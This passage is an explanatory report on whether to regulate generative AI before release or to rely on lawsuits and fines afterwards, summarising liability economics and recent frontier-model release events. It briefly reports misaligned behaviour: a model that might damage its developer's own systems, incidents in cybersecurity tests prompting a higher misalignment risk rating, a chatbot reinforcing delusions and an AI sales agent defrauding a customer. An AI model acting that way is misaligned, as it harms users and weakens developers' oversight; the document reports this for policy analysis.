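# Regulating generative AI before or after release, and the limits of firms' self-regulation

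## What does it mean to regulate generative AI before or after release?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code using patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known products. Each runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. A few firms train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and other companies build products on top of them.

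Governments can try to limit harm from generative AI before or after a firm releases a model. Release, or deployment, means making the model available to users outside the firm. Pre-deployment regulation, also called ex ante regulation, sets rules that apply before release, and sometimes an official checks compliance at that stage too. After-the-fact enforcement, or ex post enforcement, uses lawsuits, investigations, fines or court orders once someone has suffered harm or a firm has broken a rule. Release can stretch over months, and much of the argument about timing depends on what firms do during those months.

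### The life of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and filter data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training shapes how the model responds, largely by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Engineers next combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window and filters that block harmful requests. The fifth stage is release, and the sixth is monitoring and updating. The stages overlap, and developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

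The testing takes two main forms. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a fixed, scored set of hacking tasks. Red-teaming is an attempt to make the model behave harmfully, so that the firm finds its weaknesses before others do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting the model's test results, gives dates for part of this process. Anthropic tested snapshots of the model at various points in training, including a version without safeguards. Early signs of unusual capability made the firm worry that the model might damage its own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and on 7 April Anthropic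 announced that it would release the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work.

So Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks before any release. This is internal deployment, a firm's use of a model for its own work, and it means a check before release may come well after first use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. When a public product goes wrong, customers complain and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use generates no such signals, and contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before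 and during testing. Lawyers have not settled whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Enforcement after the fact is also difficult, since it can only begin once someone outside the firm learns that something went wrong.

Release also comes in degrees. A firm can offer a model through a single app, let other companies build on it through a programming interface, or let customers retrain a version for their own needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds gradual and gated release to the options, and different levels of risk may call for different ones. On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but passes certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic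 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic soon suspended both models because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, then restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to the article *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. It later updated the models to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In their system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. A regulator who wants to check a model before release would have to decide which of these events counts as the release, and whether each update needs a new check.

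Some developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Nobody can suspend those downloaded copies the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5, which customers reached through platforms that Anthropic controlled. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and that users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

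*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that after release, developers of open models cannot see how people use them or trace misuse to its source, and that their fixes reach only users who choose to install them. The paper concludes that tests before release should trigger precautions at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones. Open release also lets outside researchers examine the weights directly, and Bengio and colleagues allow that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk. But in a case about an open model, a court can award damages but has no effective way to order a recall.

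### The tools on each side of release

The lightest form of regulation before release is a disclosure duty, which requires a firm to publish information such as a summary of its training data or its safety framework. A safety framework sets out which risks the firm tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. A testing duty goes further and requires the firm to run evaluations or red-teaming. A filing duty requires it to give the results to an agency, which might not read them before the model is released. Licensing is the heaviest form, because the firm must wait for permission before it releases the model.

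In practice these approaches overlap. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes as voluntary and unpublished. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nonetheless calls it a de facto licensing system.

After release, the main tool is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence law, a firm pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product. Some liability is strict, meaning the firm pays however careful it was. Consumer-protection agencies can also act against unfair or misleading practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. Agencies and courts can impose fines, and a court can order a firm to change a product or stop offering it.

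These tools differ in whether someone must be harmed before they can be used. A negligence suit requires a victim who can show that the firm's carelessness caused the injury. An agency can fine a firm for failing to file a test report even if no one was hurt. Such a fine is hard to classify as regulation "before" or "after" release, because the duty to file applies before release but the agency may impose the fine a year after it.

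### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rule timing from scrutiny timing. Rule timing is the stage of a model's life that a rule governs. Scrutiny timing is the stage at which someone checks whether the firm complied. They also split the period before release into "ex ante", before training, and "ex interim", between training and release. A check can come at the same stage as the conduct it concerns or later, but not earlier, so the three stages give six combinations. The table gives a generative AI example of each.

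| What the rule governs | Check before training | Check after training, before release | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training:** keep medical records out of the training data | An inspector examines the dataset before the firm may start training. | The firm trains the model, and an auditor reviews its data records before release. | A chatbot reveals a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, and investigators then go through the training data. |
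| **After training, before release:** red-team the finished model for help with cyberattacks | Impossible: there is no finished model yet. | The firm sends its red-teaming results to an agency, which reads them before release. | Criminals use the model in an attack, and a court then asks whether the firm did the red-teaming. |
| **After release:** pay for harm that the model causes | Impossible: there is no harm yet. | Impossible: there is no harm yet. | A court orders the firm to compensate someone whom its chatbot's advice injured, however much testing the firm did. |

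The right-hand cell of the middle row covers an easily overlooked kind of law, which requires firms to test before release but leaves every official check until after someone is hurt. Such a law looks preventive, but officials see the test results too late to prevent that harm. Discrimination law in the United States often works this way. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the disparity starts the case, but the employer's defence depends on whether it had a business justification for adopting the tool.

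Gillis and colleagues use a small numerical model to show why a regulator might choose this arrangement deliberately. A lender picks either a risky lending rule or a conservative one. The regulator prefers the risky rule in good times, because more people get credit, and the conservative rule in a downturn. The lender earns more from the risky rule in both cases. Before launch, the lender gets a signal about the economy from its training data, and a quarter of the time the signal is that a downturn is certain.

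- With no regulation, the lender always picks the risky rule, and the regulator's expected payoff is 2.
- If the regulator heavily punishes every bad outcome, the lender retreats to the conservative rule even when risky lending would have been the better bet. The regulator's payoff is still 2.
- If the regulator inspects the lender's choice before launch, at a cost of *c*, it can require the right rule for each signal. Its payoff is 2.75 − *c*.
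- If the regulator waits, and inspects the earlier choice only when risky lending has run into a downturn, the lender picks the right rule anyway for fear of the inspection. That combination comes up a quarter of the time, so the payoff is 2.75 − *c*/4.

Waiting is better in this example because it saves three-quarters of the inspection costs and the lender behaves just as well. But the result depends on generous assumptions: the regulator can find out afterwards what the lender knew at the time, and it can impose a penalty large enough to matter. The worst outcome, risky lending in a downturn, is also mild, with a loss of 1 unit for the regulator. Gillis and colleagues consider purely after-the-fact rules less desirable in high-risk fields, and they acknowledge that delayed checks are a problem when spreading harm must be stopped at once. Whether generative AI firms face penalties large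 enough to make them careful is a question for the economics of liability.

The framework was built for algorithms that make decisions, with credit scoring as the running example, and some parts of it apply to generative AI better than others. The basic insight does apply. An inspector can test a trained model before any customer uses it, whereas a human loan officer's policy may never exist in a form that anyone could inspect in advance.

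A regulator can test a credit model more thoroughly than a chatbot. A credit model takes an applicant's financial history and returns a yes or a no, so a regulator can run it on thousands of sample applicants and count the results. A chatbot can produce any text, in reply to requests that nobody thought to test. Gillis and colleagues argue that checks on outcomes may be enough where the training data closely resemble the conditions of use, and that pre-release rules matter more where a lot remains uncertain until release. General-purpose models seem to fit the second case.

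Two of their simplifications also matter more for generative AI. They treat the firm that develops an algorithm and the firm that uses it as one, although a chatbot on a shop's website often runs on another company's model. They also assume the lender chooses its rule once, while AI developers keep updating their models. They concede that repeated testing and small internal trials blur the line between development and deployment, which fairly describes Mythos Preview's six weeks inside Anthropic.

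### Who writes the rules and who checks them

The table covers when regulation happens but not who carries it out. Under self-regulation, firms set, monitor and enforce their own standards, and no outside body can compel them. The Mythos Preview decision belongs in the middle of the table, and Anthropic filled nearly every role in that decision. It wrote the policy under which it assessed the model, ran many of the tests and decided who would get access. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran other tests. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, and states that its policy did not require it to do so.

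Under co-regulation, firms write or run the detailed controls and the state requires, checks or enforces them. American stockbrokers have worked this way for decades. A private body makes and enforces rules for its member firms, and a federal agency supervises that body. For AI, a co-regulatory law might require each developer to write a safety framework and penalise any developer that ignores its own. The same staff could run the same red-teaming as before, but an official could demand the results and act on them.

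Stanford's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) places governments on a spectrum from the largely hands-off United States to China's command-and-control approach, with the European Union's co-regulation in between. It cautions that individual AI developers' practices hardly amount to industry-wide self-regulation, though common standards may grow out of them. The United States has since become less hands-off. Charnock and colleagues list California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, among the rules that now call for periodic reports from frontier developers.

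## When does the threat of being sued or fined make a firm careful enough?

A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that is worth its cost, without the government having to work out which ones those are. Suppose a safety test costs $6 million and cuts a product's expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability) by $10 million. The firm will run the test because doing so leaves it $4 million better off. If the test would cut expected harm by only $2 million, the firm will skip it, which is also the right choice for society because the test would cost $4 million more than it saves.

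The result applies to both damages and fines, because the firm doesn't care whether its money goes to victims or to the state. But it assumes that the firm understands its own risks, has enough money to pay, and is always held liable for the harm it causes. Much of the economics of liability studies what happens when one of these assumptions fails, and whether rules set in advance would do any better.

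### Liability or regulation: four determinants

The standard comparison of liability and regulation comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between them should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives everyday examples of each.

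Liability works well when the person creating a risk understands it better than a regulator could. If someone cuts down a tree in the back yard and it hits the neighbour's garage, no regulator would have known anything useful about the tree or the garage. The case for regulation is stronger when the danger is obvious to everyone, as with driving explosives through a tunnel, or when judging the danger takes medical or ecological expertise that private parties may lack.

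Hotel fires and dam collapses can easily do more damage than the owner can pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit deters owners less than it should. In other cases nobody sues. A person with lung cancer may have no way of telling whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Some harms take decades to appear, and others do so little damage to each of many victims that none would find it worth suing.

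Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator also spends money checking people who would never have hurt anyone.

Shavell tentatively suggests that the law roughly follows this pattern, with lawsuits covering ordinary accidents and regulation covering many health and environmental hazards. He concedes that pressure from interest groups also shapes the choice between them.

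An invented example shows how the determinants conflict. Four firms each sell one product that could cause $1 billion in harm. For the one risky product, testing would cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, reducing expected harm by $10 million. For each of the other three, testing would cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.2%, reducing expected harm by $2 million. Testing costs $6 million per product, and liability is strict.

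| Policy | Products tested | Total cost | Expected harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, and firms pay for every harm | The risky one | $6m | $10m | $4m |
| Liability, and firms pay for half of harms | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A rule that every product must have a test | All four | $24m | $16m | −$8m |
| A rule that only the risky product must have a test | The risky one | $6m | $10m | $4m |
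| A $0.5m screening of each product, then a test of the risky one | The risky one | $8m | $10m | $2m |

When firms pay for only half of harms, the risky firm's own saving from testing drops from $10 million to $5 million, which is less than the test costs. The firm would test only if it had at least a 60% chance of having to pay. The blanket rule fails because the regulator can't tell the products apart and wastes $18 million testing the three safer ones. A rule that requires testing only for the risky product does as well as perfect liability, but only if the regulator already knows which product that is. Screening all four products to find out costs $2 million here, and it would stop being worthwhile above $1 million per product.

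The ranking depends on the numbers, and a crude rule does little damage when compliance is cheap. If tests cost $1.5 million each, the blanket rule would gain $10 million, while half-strength liability would gain $8.5 million because the risky firm would now test but the other three still wouldn't.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because they can lose at most $30,000 in either case.

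A firm's limited assets can distort both how much care it takes and whether it does the risky thing at all. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would bear only a small fraction of them. If the plant should never have been built, better safety equipment doesn't solve that problem.

In the invented example, a firm with $500 million in assets that always faces a lawsuit behaves like a richer firm that pays half the time. Under strict liability, the risky firm expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't test (2% of $500 million). If it tests, it spends $6 million and still expects to pay $5 million, for a total of $11 million, so it doesn't test.

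Under a negligence rule, a firm that tests owes nothing, even when harm follows, if a court would treat testing as reasonable care. The risky firm now tests, because testing costs $6 million and spares it $10 million in expected liability. It would do so with assets as low as $300 million, whereas under strict liability it would need $600 million. Shavell proves more generally that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because care removes the firm's liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. The drawback is that a careful firm pays nothing for the harm its product still does, so it may go on selling a product that does more harm than good.

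Insurance can pay for harm that a firm can't afford to, but the firms with the fewest assets have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Cover can also make people less careful. An insurer can check whether a utility has installed a safety device and set the premium accordingly, but it will have much more trouble judging how well the utility trains its operators. Once insured, the utility has less reason to train them well.

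### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell's 1983 model shows why a government might want both tools. A firm spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *h*, which differs from firm to firm. The best level of spending minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that point, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar.

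Now suppose each firm has assets of *y* and victims sue with probability *q*. The firm instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*). It acts as if the harm were smaller than it is, so it spends too little. But its spending still rises with the harm it could do, at least until that exceeds its assets.

A regulator can force firms to spend more, but it can't observe each firm's *h*, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a firm of average harm, so firms that are less dangerous than average spend too much and more dangerous ones spend too little.

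When firms face both a safety standard and the threat of a lawsuit, each spends the larger of what the standard requires and what the threat makes worthwhile. The threat leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore lower the standard to relieve low-risk firms without the dangerous firms taking less care.

Shavell gives an example in which firms' potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. If regulation were the only tool, the best standard would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

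| Firms' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool on its own | Best standard when both apply | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't lead any firm to spend much more than $80 on care, so it adds nothing to the standard. In the other two rows, combining the threat with the standard works better than using either alone.

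The model also covers dangers that the regulator understands and the firms don't. If firms underestimate a danger they all share, the best standard in the top row rises from $70 to $81. If they overestimate it, the best standard is zero because they already take more than enough care.

Shavell's argument for using both liability and regulation assumes that firms sometimes avoid paying for all the harm they cause. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without that assumption. They note that economists had generally treated liability and regulation as substitutes, to be compared on cost. In their model, firms can always pay and victims always sue, but no firm knows exactly how much care a court will demand.

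In the earlier working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), a firm subject to a negligence rule chooses its level of care, *x*, to minimise *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*). *C* is the cost of care, *A* is the expected cost of accidents, and *R* is the probability that a court will find *x* insufficient. Extra care therefore helps the firm by lowering both the expected cost of accidents and the probability of being found negligent.

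If a firm has a fairly good idea of the legal standard, it takes more care than the standard requires, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court. If it has very little idea of the standard, it spends too little on care, because extra care hardly changes its chances and it may well escape paying anyway. Both can happen even when the firm's estimate of the standard is right on average. The working paper's examples are car accidents for a well-understood risk and, in 1987, genetic engineering for a poorly understood one.

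In this model, adding a minimum safety standard always makes firms more careful. That helps if they would otherwise have spent too little on care, and does harm if they were already spending too much. The standard therefore complements liability only when firms are very unsure what courts will require, when further care is expensive, or when firms expect courts to be lenient.

Even then, the minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care. When a firm knows courts will demand at least the minimum, it raises its estimate of what they will demand and therefore takes more care than the minimum requires. This result depends on an assumption about how firms revise their beliefs and could change under different assumptions, according to the paper.

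Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found a gap in the proof. Kolstad and colleagues had used the average harm across all accidents, but a firm pays only in the cases it loses, and the accidents in those cases may be worse or milder than average. The argument works if courts award the damages expected beforehand, and if the chance of an accident is unrelated to the unknown factor that influences the court's decision. Ewerhart and Schmitz call these extra conditions mild.

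Another reason to combine liability with safety regulation is that money can't fully make up for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that, for such harms, negligence liability alone is inefficient when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the danger, and that the best policy may also include safety standards.

### The cost of checking

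Both models leave out the cost of finding out how a firm behaved. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) argues that this cost favours courts, because they examine a firm's conduct only after harm has occurred.

His example is a restaurant that could install sprinklers for $2,000. A fire does $100,000 of damage, and sprinklers cut the long-term risk of one from 4% to 1%, so they reduce expected harm by $3,000. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500.

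- If an inspector visits every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant.
- If inspectors visit at random and the penalty for having no sprinklers is $100,000, a 2% chance of a visit is just enough to make owners install them. Enforcement costs $10 per restaurant on average.
- Under negligence, a restaurant without sprinklers faces a 4% chance of paying $100,000, so the owner installs them. Fires then happen only 1% of the time, and enforcement costs $5 per restaurant.

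A 1% chance of a court case works when a 1% chance of a random inspection would not, because an owner who skips the sprinklers raises the chance of a court case to 4% but does not change the chance of an inspection.

The advantage holds even if fires aren't rare. If sprinklers cut the risk from 8% to 5%, a lawsuit after a quarter of fires would be enough to persuade owners to install them. Courts would then examine 1.25% of restaurants, fewer than the 2% that inspectors would have to visit.

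Because courts look at so few cases, they can examine each one closely. A court might ask whether the staff hung paper decorations too near a hot halogen lamp, a detail that a fire code may well leave out. Shavell concludes that obeying regulations shouldn't protect a firm from a negligence claim, since a code may omit a precaution only because courts can enforce it more cheaply.

An agency could get the same saving by waiting for a fire and then investigating and fining the owner. Shavell acknowledges this and says the real comparison is between checks made only after harm occurs and checks made whether or not it does.

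The saving disappears if the threat isn't credible. If a restaurant has only $10,000 in assets, its expected liability without sprinklers is 4% of that, or $400, so the owner won't spend $2,000 on them. An inspector who visits every restaurant can still get them installed, since a fine between $2,000 and $10,000 would be more than the sprinklers cost and the owner could still pay it. Negligence is also a weaker threat when it's hard to prove what caused the harm, but an inspector only needs to see whether the sprinklers are there. For these reasons, Shavell still favours using both negligence and inspection.

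### When courts make mistakes

Courts in the sprinkler example never make errors. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) considers what happens when courts do make errors, and focuses on safe firms that go out of business or never start.

One of their examples is a company deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. Some designs are safe enough already, and others need extra precautions. After an accident, a court can see whether the company took the precautions, but it may misjudge whether the design needed them.

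Damages high enough to make the owner of an unsafe plant take precautions can also stop someone from building a safe one. In an invented example, precautions cost $10 million, an unsafe plant without them has a 10% chance of an accident, and courts correctly identify unsafe plants 80% of the time. Damages have to be $125 million to make the owner of an unsafe plant take precautions, because 10% × 80% × $125 million is $10 million. If courts also mistake safe plants for unsafe ones 20% of the time, the owner of a safe plant with a 5% chance of an accident expects to pay $1.25 million despite having made the right decision. An owner who hoped to earn $1 million won't build the plant, even if the country would have gained far more from cleaner air or a secure energy supply.

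Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that a regulator classify designs in advance, and that courts reduce damages for owners whose designs the regulator judged safe. The right reduction depends on whether the unsafe plants that the regulator lets through by mistake do more good than harm without precautions. If they do, compliance should remove liability completely. Otherwise, courts should keep some damages, low enough not to discourage the safe firms but high enough to discourage some of the unsafe ones.

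All of this holds only if the regulator classifies designs fairly accurately, the government can't subsidise the activity, and society gains more from the activity than the firm does. If the firm captures the whole benefit, strict liability equal to the harm gives the ideal result without regulation.

This appears to contradict Shavell's view that complying with regulation should not protect a firm from liability. The views differ partly because Schwartzstein and Shleifer model a single precaution that the regulator has specifically considered, while Shavell is mainly thinking of the many precautions that no regulator has looked at. The law could consistently protect a firm from claims about precautions the regulator has considered and leave it open to claims about the rest. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think full protection might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aeroplanes. The US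 Supreme Court has made a different distinction, holding that approval by the Food and Drug Administration blocks lawsuits over medical devices but not over drugs.

### Checking a trained model before use

A regulator that classifies a design in advance has to be able to examine it. For a decision rule that a computer has learned from data, it can. Gillis and colleagues use their example of a lender to show what such a check adds. These are the payoffs behind the totals for each policy:

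| Lending rule | Lender's profit in good times | Lender's profit in a downturn | Regulator's payoff in good times | Regulator's payoff in a downturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

As before, the lender gets a bad signal a quarter of the time, which means a downturn is certain. The rest of the time it gets an encouraging signal, which means good times have a two-thirds chance and the regulator wants risky lending.

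A rule fixed before training can't respond to a signal that nobody has seen yet. The regulator could ban risky lending outright, but it would give up the gains from good times, and its payoff would be 2, the same as with no regulation.

The heavy penalty for bad outcomes fails because outcomes depend partly on luck. It cuts the lender's profit to −6 whenever risky lending coincides with a downturn. After the encouraging signal, risky lending then earns an average of 2 (two-thirds of 6, minus one-third of 6), while conservative lending earns 3, so the lender chooses the conservative option.

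A check between training and launch lets the regulator see both the signal and the rule that the lender chose. It changes the lender's choice only after the bad signal, where it raises the regulator's payoff by 3, from −1 to 2. The bad signal occurs a quarter of the time, so the average gain is 0.75. If the check costs more than that, the regulator would do better to leave the lender alone. A check made only after risky lending has been followed by a downturn is worth doing if it costs no more than 3.

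Gillis and colleagues concede that a milder penalty would also solve this case. If the regulator only takes away the lender's profit after a bad outcome, risky lending is worth 4 after the encouraging signal and nothing after the bad one. The lender then makes the right choice after either signal without any inspection.

But that solution can easily fail. Suppose the bad signal still leaves a 40% chance of good times. Risky lending is then worth 2.4 to the lender even with the penalty, compared with 2.2 for conservative lending, so the lender takes the risk. A somewhat larger penalty would stop it, but a lender with nothing left can't pay one. The same judgment-proof problem would defeat an inspection after the downturn, because that also relies on a penalty. A check before launch still works, because the regulator can refuse to allow the risky rule. Gillis and colleagues therefore recommend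 enforcement before launch when little punishment is possible afterwards.

The check is only as good as the inspector's understanding of the model. A modern lending model may be too complex for anyone to understand fully, and the lender may keep parts of it secret, so the regulator often has to work from a simplified description. That can be enough if it covers the point on which the regulator and the lender disagree. In the example, a summary that separates risky lending from everything else would be enough. A summary that identifies only plainly inaccurate rules, without distinguishing risky from conservative lending, would be useless because neither side wants an inaccurate rule. The regulator can also stress-test the model by running it on selected cases or a hypothetical downturn and examining its decisions.

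Rules about inputs may be the best option left where a check would cost too much. They work best when the regulator is worried about the input itself, such as a lender's use of race to set prices. Even then, a model can often infer the forbidden fact if it has enough permitted data.

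## Does generative AI meet the conditions under which after-the-fact enforcement works?

Generative AI meets some of Shavell's conditions for relying on liability and fails others, and the result depends heavily on the kind of harm. Three examples help to show this:

- A chatbot falsely tells a user that a named mayor took bribes.
- Someone uses an image generator to make sexual images of a former partner and posts them online.
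- A terrorist group uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon, which kills a very large number of people.

### How generative AI differs from predictive AI

Governments developed many of their tools for overseeing AI, such as audits and impact assessments, with predictive models in mind. A predictive model does one job, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways generative models differ.

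Generative AI models are general-purpose, so the same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or fix a computer program. Each use has its own dangers and often its own body of law. The features these uses share are mostly technical, such as the computing power used to train the model, and are poor predictors of the harm any one use might do.

Generative AI models are also harder to test than a credit model, because they have no single task and so no obvious set of right answers. Developers rely on general tests, such as those for reasoning or bias, which may be poor predictors of how a model will behave once another firm has retrained it and put it in a product.

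Generative models raise legal problems that predictive AI seldom did, including defamation, voice-cloning fraud and help with weapons. Each belongs to a field with its own experts and attitude to risk. Responsibility is also spread along a chain of companies. One firm trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds an app, so the first firm may know nothing about the model's final use.

Generative AI can be used for many purposes and is difficult to test, which makes it harder to write good rules in advance, but lawsuits afterwards are also harder to win because a long chain of companies is involved.

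### Who understands the risk?

AI developers know far more about their models than any official. By Shavell's reasoning, this favours liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes an enormous gap in expertise between the leading developers and almost everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic specialists.

Developers can't foresee many of the uses of a general-purpose model, and when they can foresee a use, they often can't predict what the model will produce. This matters in court because a defendant usually isn't liable for harm it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Wang and colleagues point out that courts don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan over the phone. But Wang and colleagues think AI developers should still bear some responsibility, because they can control the systems they release and have great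 market power.

The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a firm from investigating a danger. If a developer commissions a study that finds its chatbot reinforces users' delusions, a victim's lawyer can show a jury the study, evidence that wouldn't exist if the developer hadn't investigated. Ramakrishnan generally defends negligence law, but considers liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society relies on these same firms to discover what their models can do. Legislatures could reduce the problem by making a firm pay extra damages if it failed to look for the harm or to hire independent evaluators to do so.

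Regulators face the same uncertainty and have less information. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that nobody can determine this by examining the model alone, because harm depends on how people use it.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) similarly criticises a draft of the EU's AI Act for requiring training data to be "free of errors and complete". No dataset stays that way, because facts change and people keep some information private. The paper proposes making liability the main tool instead, so that each firm has to know what went into its system and how to retrain it after a breach of the law.

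According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), even a very detailed list of risks will miss some harms that appear only once people use a system. A court doesn't need such a list because it deals with whatever harm has occurred. This is an advantage of liability, provided the harm is small enough for a court to put right.

### Could the firm pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most any company can insure against commercially. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors put in more money. These conclusions rest on figures from mid-2025,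 and OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown a great deal since.

The largest developers can pay for everyday harms, but the companies that build products on their models often can't. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) gives the example of firms that sell AI legal advice. Many are young companies with little money, and their potential liability far exceeds their assets.

No firm could pay for the worst harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. If courts awarded only $1 million per death, the damages would come to $1 trillion, which by Trout's figures is nearly all the combined surplus capital of US property and casualty insurers. A firm that could not pay the damages for a hundred thousand deaths has no financial reason to care whether a disaster kills that many people or a million.

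The prospect of bankruptcy could even make a firm more reckless. Ramakrishnan considers a developer that has already caused enormous harm and is waiting for the verdict. If it expects to lose everything, it may rush out something dangerous in the hope of earning enough to survive, because a second disaster wouldn't add to its losses.

One remedy proposed in the Noema article is punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as a punishment. These could work only if courts imposed them after smaller accidents, while the firm could still pay. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), instead proposes copying the law on nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for AI catastrophes up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. The cap would be well above what the firm could pay on its own, so victims could recover more than they would from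 an uninsured firm with unlimited liability. But compulsory insurance is itself a rule that applies before any harm occurs.

### Would anyone sue?

Victims can't sue over harm they don't know about, and the mayor may never learn what a chatbot told a stranger in private. Some victims can't afford to sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* points out that people often turn to AI for legal help because they can't pay a lawyer, and they would need a lawyer to sue over bad advice.

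People harmed by AI also need a legal claim. American negligence law usually doesn't compensate people who have only lost money or suffered emotional distress. If a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the developer's duty of care to cover AI behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. The proposal would also let juries infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction, partly because many of the experts who could explain what went wrong have ties to the industry.

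The victim then has to identify the right defendant. A court can usually tell a faulty part from the larger product that contains it. But Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can separate a model in this way once another firm has adapted it, so deciding who is responsible will take expensive litigation. Identifying the defendant is harder still when the firms are in different countries. Tran considers it unsettled whether the American developer of an open model is liable at all if a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on the model and the chatbot gives bad advice.

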